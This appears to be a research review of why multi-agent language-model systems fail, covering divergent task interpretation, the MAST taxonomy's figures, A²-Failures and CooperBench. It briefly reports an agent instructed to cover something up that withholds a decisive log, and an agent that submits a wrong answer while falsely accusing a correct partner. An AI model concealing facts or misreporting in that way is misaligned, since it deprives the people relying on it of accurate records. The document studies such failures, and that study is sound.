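# Inconsistent task interpretation as a cause of failure in multi-agent language model systems

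## What it means for agents to read the same task differently

A multi-agent system is a group of language model agents that exchange messages or work products to complete one task. Each agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which answers in text) with its own instructions, message history and, usually, tools such as a search engine or a database. Organisations build these systems to do research, write code and handle customer requests. The systems often fail, and people who read the logs keep finding the same kinds of problems. One agent does work assigned to another, two agents understand the task differently, or one agent objects and the rest carry on.

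These systems may fail because their agents misunderstand each other, but they may also fail because the underlying models are weak. A weak model would fail many of these tasks on its own, and the combined errors of several weak models can look like a misunderstanding even when there was none.

### From one request to several assignments

In one standard design, an agent or program called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. A lead agent receives the user's question, draws up a plan and saves it. It creates several subagents, each with a separate message history, and gives each one a piece of the question. The subagents search in parallel and send back their findings. The lead agent merges these, decides whether it needs more, and hands the finished text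 to a final agent that adds the citations.

Everything a subagent knows about its job comes from its brief. The role specification in the brief defines what the agent is responsible for and what it must leave to others. Anthropic's engineers concluded, after seeing short briefs fail, that a brief also needs an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains.

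Agents' narrow view of the task is partly deliberate. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer support agent receives a summary of an order in 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments). The full order history would have taken up more than 2,000 tokens and crowded out the technical problem the agent was supposed to solve. But an agent with a narrow view has little to check an ambiguous brief against. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that agents given delegated work generally cannot see the full task. In Anthropic's research system, as of June 2025, the subagents could not coordinate with each other while they worked, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started, so incompatible pieces of work would not be brought together until the merge.

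### A sales report with two kinds of day

Suppose a retailer asks for net sales for each day in March. The orchestrator has one agent total each day's sales and another total each day's refunds, then subtracts the refunds from the sales. Neither the retailer nor the orchestrator has specified which time zone defines a day. The sales agent uses New York dates, while the refund agent uses dates in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in early March.

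A customer places a $200 order at 23:30 New York time on 3 March, then cancels it at 23:45 and gets the money back. The sales agent uses New York time and records the sale under 3 March. The refund agent uses UTC, in which the refund happens at 04:45 on 4 March, so it records the refund under 4 March. This makes the total for 3 March $200 too high and the total for 4 March $200 too low. The monthly total is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the error.

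Each agent did competent work on its own reading of the task. A reading is what an agent takes its assignment to require, as shown by what it says and does, so the definition does not depend on whether language models really understand anything. The retailer's request is an underspecified task because its wording allows several readings that lead to different results. The two agents have divergent readings, meaning that they read a shared task in incompatible ways and each acts on its own reading. The order would have cancelled out on 3 March if both had used New York dates, or on 4 March if both had used UTC.

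Older research describes what is missing here. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity hold mutually. What a speaker says becomes common ground only when the partner has given evidence of understanding it and both believe that the partner has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. People look for positive evidence, such as a fitting reply, and not just the absence of complaints. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) builds a related requirement into a formal theory of shared plans for artificial agents. Under its definition, a group has a collaborative plan only if its members mutually believe in a recipe for the action, at least a partial one, intend the whole action, intend that their partners succeed, and have plans for the parts.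 In the paper's example of a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer and Dan the lasagna, and neither needs the details of the other's plan so long as they do not both want the same pan at once. They make the dessert together, so both must know how they will make it. Net sales in the retailer's report are like the dessert. The agents did not need to share their methods, but they needed a mutual belief about where one day ends and the next begins, and dividing the request did not create one. A tidy table of refunds by date makes the problem harder to notice, because a person would accept such a fitting reply as evidence of understanding.

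*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) attributes misreading between agents to language itself. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and many different states can produce the same sentence, so an agent that receives the sentence may reconstruct a different state from the one that produced it. This argument shows that misreading is always possible, as it is between people, who manage by checking. It does not measure how often agents misread each other or how often it matters.

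### Four causes and one set of figures

Three small changes to the story produce the same wrong figures in the report, but from causes other than agents reading the task differently. In each, the retailer wants New York dates.

Agents can also share a misreading. Suppose both agents use UTC and the sale takes place at noon on 3 March instead. The sale now falls on 3 March in either time zone, but both agents still date the refund 4 March, so they agree and are both wrong. We can expect this in practice because, according to Reid and colleagues, agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, and their agreement is then mistaken for confirmation.

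An information asymmetry exists when one agent lacks facts that another has. In the example of the sale at 23:30, this can cause an error even if both agents correctly aim for New York dates. The refund table records times in UTC but doesn't label them, and only the sales agent has a note in its context explaining this. The refund agent sees 04:45 on 4 March, mistakes it for New York time, and files the refund under 4 March.

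A capability limit is a fault that an agent would show even if it interpreted the task correctly and had all the information. For example, the refund agent might have the note and subtract five hours from 04:45 to get 23:45, but forget to move the date back. A single agent doing the whole job could make the same mistake.

What separates the four cases is which repair works.

| Cause | Make the two agents agree | Tell both that the retailer wants New York dates | Pass on the note about the refund table | Use a model that converts dates correctly |
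|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent readings | Works for this order | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Shared misreading | No effect | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Information asymmetry | No effect | No effect | Works | No effect |
| Capability limit | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works |

The logs are much less useful. In all four runs the orchestrator receives the same two lines, sales of $200 on 3 March and refunds of $200 on 4 March. The trace, which is the full log of a run's messages, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs, contains more but may not be enough. In every case except the capability limit, the refund agent could send the database the same query, grouping refunds by the date in the time column. Only the reasoning text could show why the agent chose that query, and only if the agent wrote its reason down.

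Researchers who label real traces run into the same difficulty. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the study behind the widely used MAST taxonomy, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn that similar surface behaviours can have different root causes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) label a behaviour by its part in the failure, not by its wording alone. When a group's answer drifts from round to round, they count the drift as a failure of consensus if it keeps the majority unstable, and as a failure of recovery if it pulls agents away from a correction they already had. This is sensible, but it means each label already contains a judgement about what went wrong.

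The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme called AgentAsk that draws similar distinctions between causes. It sorts faults in the handoff from one agent to the next into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. Data gaps and capability gaps correspond roughly to information asymmetry and capability limits, and referential drift is at least related to divergent readings. Shared misreadings have no obvious place in the scheme, as one would expect, since two agents that make the same mistake can hand off work without a fault.

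Actual runs are also less clear-cut than the table. If the sales agent used New York dates because it had seen an email about closing the books at midnight in New York, and the refund agent had not seen that email, then a missing fact caused the different readings. A limit of the model could also have allowed them, if a better model would have responded to the retailer's vague request by asking which time zone to use.

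Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that raises the same issue. An agent managing a power grid reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that it is within its technical limits but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. Demand surges and the substation fails again. Reid and colleagues attribute the blackout to the difference between the two meanings rather than to an error. Arguably, the second agent also had a capability limit, because a competent press officer would have asked for clarification before making the announcement.

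### How the problem shows up in reports

Published studies report faults as failure modes and rarely mention divergent readings. A failure mode is a named kind of fault in a taxonomy, which someone applies to a trace as a label. The labels relevant here come in three forms.

One is role violation, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes as an agent acting outside its designated role. In the retailer's case, the refund agent might notice that the figures look odd and start editing the sales table. Perhaps it read "make sure the totals are right" as covering both tables, while the sales agent read its own role as covering sales alone. The two agents would then have different understandings of who does what. But Reid and colleagues also observe that agents can drift out of their roles simply because a long run has filled their context, in which case the cause is a limit of the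 model.

The original example is a case of mismatched understanding. Such cases also appear under labels for agents that proceed despite an ambiguity or act on a wrong assumption instead of asking. These labels can fit a single confused agent, so a label alone does not show that two agents understood the task differently.

Disagreement can also go unresolved, as when the sales agent remarks that a refund seems to have landed on the wrong day, the refund agent repeats its figure, and the orchestrator publishes the report anyway. Pitre and colleagues found many cases of this general kind, in which agents ignored dissent and did not take up corrections. But such disagreement does not necessarily mean that the agents read the task differently. The agents in that study were debating, so they all worked on the same question and compared answers. Two debaters can read a question identically and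 still disagree about the answer because one of them has reasoned badly.

### What share of failures

The question, then, is causal. What share of failed runs would have succeeded had the agents' readings been aligned and their abilities left unchanged?

"Aligned" needs some care. If it means only that the agents agree with each other, they might agree on the wrong thing. If it means that every agent receives the intended reading, the repair will also rescue runs that failed through a shared misreading, where there was no divergence to begin with. The way out is to give every agent the intended reading but count only the runs in which readings did diverge:

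share = (failed runs with divergent readings that would have succeeded had every agent held the intended reading) ÷ (all failed runs)

Everything else stays fixed, including the models, the tools and the facts each agent has about the world. Reid and colleagues point out that a language model can respond differently under identical conditions because its output involves random sampling. Some failed runs would therefore succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. A fair estimate has to compare aligned reruns with plain reruns and attribute only the difference to alignment.

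This share can be higher or lower than the proportion of failed runs in which a divergence is visible. Suppose a careful reader of the traces finds divergent readings in 40 of 100 hypothetical failed runs. Aligning the agents' readings would have prevented 15 of these failures. In the other 25 runs, the divergence did no harm or another fault would have caused the failure anyway. Alignment would also have prevented 5 failures in which the agents diverged without leaving any sign of it, for example because none of them mentioned the time zone it had assumed. Divergence therefore accounts for 20% of the failures, although it is visible in 40%.

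Pitre and colleagues labelled the errors in 500 debates that ended in the correct answer, using a prompt that hid the outcome. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the successful debates and 35% of the failed ones. If most successful runs contain a fault, finding one in a failed run does little to explain why it failed. The debates were among open-weight models, many of them small, so the figures may not apply to other systems.

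Coordination loss is a different quantity that is easier to measure. It is the score of one agent given the whole task and all the information (the solo baseline) minus the score of a team on the same tasks. If one agent solves 70 tasks in 100 and a team solves 55, the coordination loss is 15 points. This figure does not isolate divergent readings either, because it includes all losses from dividing the work, such as facts lost in handoffs and duplicated effort. It is also a net figure, since a team may solve some tasks that the single agent could not.

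Finally, the shares of different causes need not add up to 100%. If either a clear instruction about dates or a better model that asked about them would have led the refund agent to get the report right, the run counts towards both causes. If the agent needed both, the run counts towards neither, because neither change alone would have fixed it. So if 60% of failed runs in an experiment succeed with stronger models, divergent readings could still explain more than 40% of the failures.

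## What failure taxonomies record about roles, misunderstanding and disagreement

The most widely cited figures on why multi-agent systems fail come from MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues that sorts the faults in 1,642 traces into 14 failure modes. No mode is specifically for agents interpreting the same task differently, so anyone estimating how often this happens must first work out which modes could include it.

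### How the labels came about

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, in which categories come from the data instead of a preset list. Six experts read 150 traces, noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes into failure modes. The traces came from five software frameworks for running teams of agents. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies, with agents playing programmers, reviewers and managers. HyperAgent has a planner that directs other agents to search, edit and run code. In the AppWorld team, a supervisor gives work to specialists in services such as Gmail and Spotify. AG2, a general-purpose framework, here paired two agents on school mathematics problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on the labelling alone.

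Three of the annotators then tested whether the definitions were clear enough to share by separately labelling five traces. They hardly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) After rewriting, merging and dropping definitions, they scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The paper's headline figure for all 15 traces is 0.88, which equals the average of the last two scores. These results are good evidence that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the labels identify causes, since three people can agree that an agent ignored another agent without knowing why.

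A language model, OpenAI's o1, did most of the labelling because there were too many traces (1,642) to read by hand. The researchers gave it the definitions and some examples, then compared its labels with the human ones from the final round. The kappa was 0.77. About one in six of the labels o1 applied were ones the humans had not, and it missed nearly a quarter of the labels the humans had applied. Errors of that size matter little for a common failure mode, but they could easily double or halve the count for a rare one. On traces from two further frameworks, Magentic-One and OpenManus, which had not been used to write the definitions, kappa was 0.79.

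The full collection covers these seven frameworks. Its percentages mostly describe systems built on models from 2024 and early 2025, of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

### The fourteen modes

MAST's three categories are system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The table gives the share of each failure mode in version 3 of the paper, which has 1,642 traces, and in version 2, which has about 200.

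| Mode | What the label records | Version 3 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (all) | | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned responsibilities | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes completed steps | 15.7% | 17.1% |
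| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent drops recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | 9.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (all) | | 32.3% | 36.9% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete data and does not ask | 6.8% | 11.7% |
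| 2.3 Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the objective | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent keeps back facts that could affect another's decisions | 0.85% | 1.7% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Task verification (all) | | 23.5% | 21.3% |
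| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the goal | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | The agents check the work but do it wrongly | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The categories add up to 100%, so these are shares of labels, not of failed runs. One run can carry several labels.

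No row in the table specifically covers agents that understand the task differently, or a disagreement that nobody settles. The closest to the first is mode 2.2, which fits a single confused agent just as well. Mode 2.5 covers an agent that disregards a colleague, which is one way of leaving a disagreement open. But two agents can also listen carefully, keep their own views and hand over incompatible work, and MAST has no label for that. The taxonomy of debates by Pitre and colleagues does have categories for failures of consensus and of recovery.

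Modes 2.2 and 3.2 might both fit the retailer's sales report, in which one agent used New York dates and the other used UTC. Neither agent asked about the time zone (2.2), and nobody checked the daily figures (3.2). But an annotator would first have to notice the ambiguity, which both agents missed. If the messages don't show that the agents interpreted a task differently, the failure would probably get a verification label or no label.

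The example traces in MAST's appendix show that its labels fit the causes only loosely. In the example for mode 2.2, an AppWorld team is asked to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asks the supervisor for an access token, a temporary code that lets a program use an account. The supervisor looks up the account passwords, and the team uses a password as the token. This looks very much like two agents attaching different meanings to a request, but it could just as well be one agent not knowing what an access token was.

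In the example for mode 2.5, two agents disagree openly even though both interpret the task correctly. They must work out how much longer a painter needs if he has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent answers 14 hours because it subtracts the finished rooms twice. It then reviews the second agent's correct solution and itself calculates that 84 minus 35 is 49, but still accuses the other agent of a calculation error and submits 14. The first agent failed both to do the arithmetic and to recognise a correct answer.

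One clear case of misunderstanding is labeled as other kinds of failure. In a HyperAgent run, the executor tells the planner that some output is just an example, but the planner thanks it for running the test and providing the results. The appendix labels this run as role violation and information withholding because another agent had thought about solutions, which was not its job, and then did not share them.

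### Adding up the labels

The labels can still give a rough idea of scale. A narrow count would include the three modes closest to the complaints about roles, misunderstanding and disagreement. Role violation (1.2) is included because an agent that leaves its role may have a different idea of who does what. Failure to ask for clarification (2.2) is included because agents can resolve an ambiguity differently if none of them asks about it. Ignored input (2.5) is included because it is MAST's only label for one agent disregarding another's view.

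1.5% + 6.8% + 1.9% = 10.2%

A broader count includes three more failure modes that different interpretations of the task could cause, though they often have other causes. An agent that breaks a requirement (1.1) may have interpreted it differently from the other agents, and one that drifts off the objective (2.3) may be pursuing a different objective. An agent that withholds information (2.4) may misunderstand what the other agents need for the shared task.

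10.2% + 11.8% + 7.4% + 0.85% = 30.25%

Neither total appears in MAST. Both are sums of its published shares, and someone else could reasonably choose different failure modes to add. The same sums on version 2 give 12.3% and 32.1%. This is more reassuring about the totals than about their parts, because between the two versions the share for failing to ask for clarification fell by over 40% and the share for ignored input rose about elevenfold.

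The 10% and 30% figures are shares of labels, and most of the labels in the wider count have explanations other than divergent readings. The figures therefore don't show that divergent readings cause between 10% and 30% of failures. In one of the appendix's examples of derailment, the problem states that Courtney reported an audience of 48 and asks for the audience size according to Courtney. The assistant calculates by how many people she overstated the audience and answers 8. It had lost track of the question, and the other agent had no competing interpretation of it.

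The true figure could also be higher than 30%, because neither count includes mode 1.5. In MAST's example of that mode, two agents clearly disagree about whether a task is finished. The assistant says that it cannot solve a mathematics problem because information is missing, and the second agent keeps telling it to continue.

Some of these labels also appear in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues had the model annotator label ChatDev and MetaGPT runs without telling it which had succeeded. The percentages they report fit 30 runs of each framework, with 22 successes and 38 failures in total. If those counts are right, failure to ask for clarification occurred in two successes and two failures, and breaking a task requirement was slightly more common among the successes (6 of 22) than the failures (8 of 38). Role violation and ignored input did not occur. Of the six modes in the wider count,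 only information withholding was confined to failed runs, and it occurred in two of them. These numbers are far too small to show that the faults are harmless, but they also provide very little evidence that the faults are more common in failed runs, which is needed to treat the labels as causes of failure.

Mode 2.6 is the largest part of MAST's "inter-agent misalignment" category, accounting for 13.2 of its 32.3 percentage points, or about 40%. It is defined as a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and that same agent's actions, so it does not require a second agent. The category, which covers about a third of MAST's failures, therefore includes many that need not involve misunderstanding or disagreement between agents.

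Some cases in Mode 2.6 do involve a handoff between agents. In the appendix's example, a HyperAgent navigator works out how to fix a bug in a code-checking tool but sends the planner only the location of the relevant code, so the planner starts investigating a problem the navigator has already solved. The navigator's failure to share information in the earlier HyperAgent run was almost the same event, but the appendix lists it under role violation and information withholding. Mode 2.6 therefore includes some lost information, although no one has published how much. It does not obviously include different interpretations of the task, since the navigator and the planner were trying to fix the same bug.

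### Where the 79% figure comes from

Later papers often cite MAST for a much stronger claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) says MAST's headline result is that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination issues "rather than from base-model limitations". *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from multi-agent failures, also cites MAST as showing that most failures come from specification and coordination defects, not base-model weaknesses.

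The 79% is the sum of the first two categories in version 2, 41.8% and 36.9%. In version 3 the same sum is 76.5%, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who refer to more than 1,600 traces, have applied the old percentage to the new dataset. This error is minor, but the contrast introduced by "rather than" is a serious problem because MAST did not measure it.

MAST has no label for failures that come from the limits of a model, so its annotations can't show how common they are. Verification failures make up 21% of the total, and an agent that checks a chess program without testing illegal moves may well be showing the limits of its model. The other 79% includes agents that repeat finished steps, break explicit requirements and act against their own reasoning, all of which a weak model could do in a well-designed system. The split also depends on an attribution rule. If an early mistake gets past the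 verifier, MAST classifies the failure under the early mistake and not under verification.

The names of MAST's categories can obscure why an agent failed. Cemri and colleagues describe the first category as failures that originate in system design and in poor or ambiguous prompts, but MAST includes every broken requirement there, whatever led the agent to break it. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the problem lies in design. The researchers acknowledge that when an agent disobeys its task or role, the system may be badly designed or the prompt poor, but the model may also have failed to understand the instruction, or understood it and not followed it.

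Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it produced a game with a small fixed list of words. They then told it explicitly not to use a fixed word bank, and it used one again. They attribute the failure to how the system is designed to interpret specifications. Unlike the first prompt, the second was not open to interpretation, so the repeated failure counts against ambiguity as the cause. The system's design may have garbled the instructions before they reached the programmer agent, or the model may not have followed them. Giving the explicit prompt to a single agent would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

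*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, makes a weaker claim. It repeats MAST's figures of 42% and 37% as "one reported breakdown" and draws no contrast with the base model. The stronger claim does have a source in MAST's text, where Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures arise from organisation and coordination, not from the limitations of individual agents. They base this argument on experiments in which they changed the design and kept the model, not on the percentages.

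### Changing the design, changing the model

Two of these experiments used ChatDev with GPT-4o on 32 programming tasks, such as a two-player chess game and a body mass index calculator. The original system solved 25% of the tasks. Clearer role specifications raised this to 34.4%. A separate change, which made the team check its work against the task's high-level objective, raised it from 25% to 40.6%.

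ChatDev succeeded on 8 tasks originally, 11 with the new roles and 13 with the new check. Gains of three and five tasks are not far outside what random variation between runs could produce. Even if the new check broke none of the eight programs that had worked before, chance alone would make all five changes go the same way about one time in 16. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new roles and to 91.5% with the new check.

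The changes also did several things at once. An agent playing the chief product officer had been ending discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints, so the new role specifications allowed only senior agents to close a conversation. That change repaired the roles, but the same set of prompts also told the test engineer to look for edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones, which would help even an agent working alone. The second experiment replaced a fixed sequence of steps with a loop that ran until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until the system reached a maximum number of rounds. This loop catches departures from the objective, but it also gives the same model more attempts at the program. These results therefore support the view that design matters, but they do not show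 that the agents had been reading the task differently. Even with the better design, 19 of the 32 programs still failed.

A companion experiment on AG2 suggests that the value of a design depends on the model running it. The original arrangement paired a student agent with an assistant that could run code. Cemri and colleagues instead split the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and tested this arrangement on 200 mathematics problems, with six repetitions. Accuracy rose significantly with GPT-4o, from 84.25% to 88.83%, but not with the older GPT-4, where it went from 84.75% to 85.50%. Improving the prompt in the original arrangement, with clearer structure and a section on verification, raised accuracy to between 89% and 90% on both models.

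The appendices also compare two models within the same framework, MetaGPT. On 100 programming tasks, runs with GPT-4o received substantially fewer labels for system design and misalignment failures than runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both had many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions or at the social reasoning that collaboration requires.

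The comparison of two open-weight models shows a larger difference. It covers 400 traces from ChatDev and MetaGPT, with agents running on either Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters, or CodeLlama, an older model with 7 billion. The table gives the total of the published counts for each failure mode.

| Labels | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
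| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| Task verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |
| Narrow count (1.2, 2.2 and 2.5) | 7 | 17 | 103 | 67 |

Across the two frameworks, CodeLlama received 418 misalignment labels and Qwen 66. Counting only the labels for leaving roles, failing to ask and ignoring colleagues, CodeLlama received 170 and Qwen 24. If the traces divide evenly among the four combinations of model and framework, switching to the stronger model removed about six in seven of these labels with no change to the framework. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labels reflect coordination defects rather than model limits. Divergent readings of the task could still be a real cause, because a stronger model may be better at guessing the intended reading or asking for it. CodeLlama is very weak by the standards of 2026, so the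 next improvement in models may not bring a similar gain.

The framework also affects which failures occur. With Qwen, moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut the system design labels from 230 to 51 but raised the verification labels from 29 to 130. The pattern was similar with GPT-4o, where MetaGPT had far fewer system design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but considerably more verification failures. This may be because MetaGPT relies on detailed operating procedures, while ChatDev has dedicated phases for review and testing.

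The number of faults that MAST attributes to system design also depends on the difficulty of the task. With AG2 and GPT-4o held constant, it rose from 0.53 per trace on school mathematics to 1.19 on olympiad problems.

### Newer models and separate files

More recent models make some of the same kinds of mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Its taxonomy, A²-Failures, has 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping facts and records consistent, verification, and conduct.

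The setting differs from MAST's. Each agent works for its own principal, the person or organisation it represents, and runs in a sealed environment with its own documents and tools. It can look up other agents in a directory and message them, but it cannot see their files. In some scenarios the principals have opposing interests, and failures there may come from deliberate concealment. Of the 488 scenarios, the 374 cooperative ones are relevant to agents with a shared goal. In the largest group of these, a lead agent prepares a legal document while two to four specialists hold some of the sources. In another, a coordinator resolves customer cases using records that other agents keep.

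Three of the modes concern how agents understand a shared task. Scope distortion occurs when an agent drops, changes or broadens a constraint while passing on work, such as a price ceiling, a limit on renewals or a need for approval. The last agent in the chain may then follow its assignment exactly and still exceed what the principal allowed. This can create divergent readings, in which the first agent takes the task to include a limit and the second does not. It can equally be an information asymmetry, if the second agent never received the limit.

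One customer case shows how missing information can look like a difference in interpretation. A coordinator asked a legal specialist about a discount and received an approval with conditions, including a 7% cap on renewals. It never passed the approval record to the agent in charge of the customer database, and the final entry failed the checks for applying the terms. The database agent did not interpret the cap differently, because no one had told it about the cap. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this as delegation without integration, in which a lead agent does not use what other agents send back.

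In the second mode, the misdirected request, an agent is wrong about what information a colleague has. In a legal scenario, a lead agent briefed a technical specialist at length on a memo from the lead's own files and asked for an analysis. The specialist exposed the mistake by replying that it had only an internal investigation report, not the memo. Other specialists in the same position did the work from the assumptions in the brief and gave no sign that anything was missing. That response is more dangerous because the lead receives an apparently competent answer and has no reason to check it.

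Inconsistent records, the third mode, comes closest to the retailer's report. Two agents file records that must agree but do not. Messages between the agents do not prevent this, because a fact can come up in conversation and never reach either agent's record. The detailed example comes from a non-cooperative security scenario. An incident commander instructed to cover something up withheld a decisive log entry, and its record and the investigator's gave different causes for the same incident. The example shows that capable agents can file conflicting records even after discussing the conflict, but it is weak evidence of how often honest agents do so because they understood the task differently.

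Shekkizhar and colleagues match their failure modes to the nearest ones in MAST. They pair scope distortion with disobeying the task specification (1.1), and the misdirected request with failing to ask for clarification (2.2). These matches give some support for including modes 1.1 and 2.2 in the counts above. Inconsistent records have no counterpart in MAST.

In many of the cooperative failures, the agents never communicated, so they could not have misunderstood each other. Whether a lead contacted its specialists depended mostly on whether the task named the documents they held, not on whether the directory listed them. One lead, asked for a notice telling a client to preserve evidence, contacted none of its four colleagues and explained that they had "no role in this deliverable". Another, comparing expert estimates of market share, reported that the main expert report had not been provided,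 although a specialist it never contacted had the report. The first lead arguably misread its task, but the specialists did not act at all, so they were not following a different reading.

Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often, so their frequency remains unknown. The taxonomy records failures that come from the separation between agents and leaves out generic model flaws, so A²-Failures, like MAST, cannot show how the two compare in size. It contains hints that individual ability still matters. In one cooperative scenario, the team had to name the winner of the 2026 World Cup and only one agent could reach the web. When that agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, the built-in browser refused two requests, and the agent told the others that it had no access. The team scored zero. When the agent with web access ran in OpenAI's Codex, it fetched the page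 with a shell command, and the team got the answer right. The assignment and available access were the same in both runs, but the model and the software around it both changed, so either could account for the difference.

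## The view that multi-agent failure arises between the agents

Besides their experiments, Cemri and colleagues offer arguments from organisation theory and psychology for the view that many failures arise between the agents.

### Capable agents in a badly built team

An organisation can employ skilled people and still fail badly if its structure is wrong, for example if nobody has decided who checks the work or who can stop it. Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, has found that well-defined design principles can prevent such failures. Cemri and colleagues apply this to teams of agents and conjecture that better base models alone will not remove every failure in their taxonomy. They cite their ChatDev experiments in support.

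The data in "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" cannot settle the conjecture. The researchers focused MAST, their taxonomy, on failures that better design, coordination or checking could reduce, so it naturally contains many of them. They also accept that high reliability may require better models as well as better organisation. Models often do the organising themselves. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the lead agent writes the subagents' briefs, so a more capable lead could organise the team better.

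The argument from psychology concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or needs. In one AppWorld run, a phone agent did not tell the supervisor what format a username had to take, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. Cemri and colleagues describe such cases as a collapse of theory of mind, in which agents fail to model what other agents need to know. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which fix the format of messages between agents and tools, would not have helped, because the phone agent's message was missing a fact. Cemri and colleagues saw these faults even among agents that shared a framework and communicated in ordinary language.

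They suggest two remedies: designing messages to include the right content, and training models to infer what their partners need. The second remedy is in some tension with their conjecture about base models, since a model that had learned to do this would be a better base model.

### Two agents, two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one agent would have done better than a team, which a taxonomy of team failures does not show. The benchmark, from Stanford University and the software company SAP, contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each task pairs two features that developers might add to the same version of a program. The researchers wrote joint solutions to prove that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the separate reference solutions conflict. The features are small, averaging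 52 changed lines.

Each agent receives a description of one feature and works in its own copy of the program. It cannot see its partner's description or code. It can send messages at any time, and the partner receives them at its next step. When both agents finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The team succeeds only if both sets of tests pass. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

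| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Coordination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 21 points |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 22 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 8 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 2 points |

Khatua and colleagues say in summary that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed 25% of the time in teams, roughly half the solo rate. By their counts, teams solved slightly more than half as many tasks as one agent did (55% to 58%).

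Misunderstanding is only one possible cause of this large loss. The solo agent has both descriptions and can run the combined program as it works, while each agent in a team has only one description and cannot run the combined program before the final test.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds a feature, some decline is inevitable because more features have to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 68.6% for two features would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are well below these, which fits the view that coordination gets harder as a team grows, although the sample is small.

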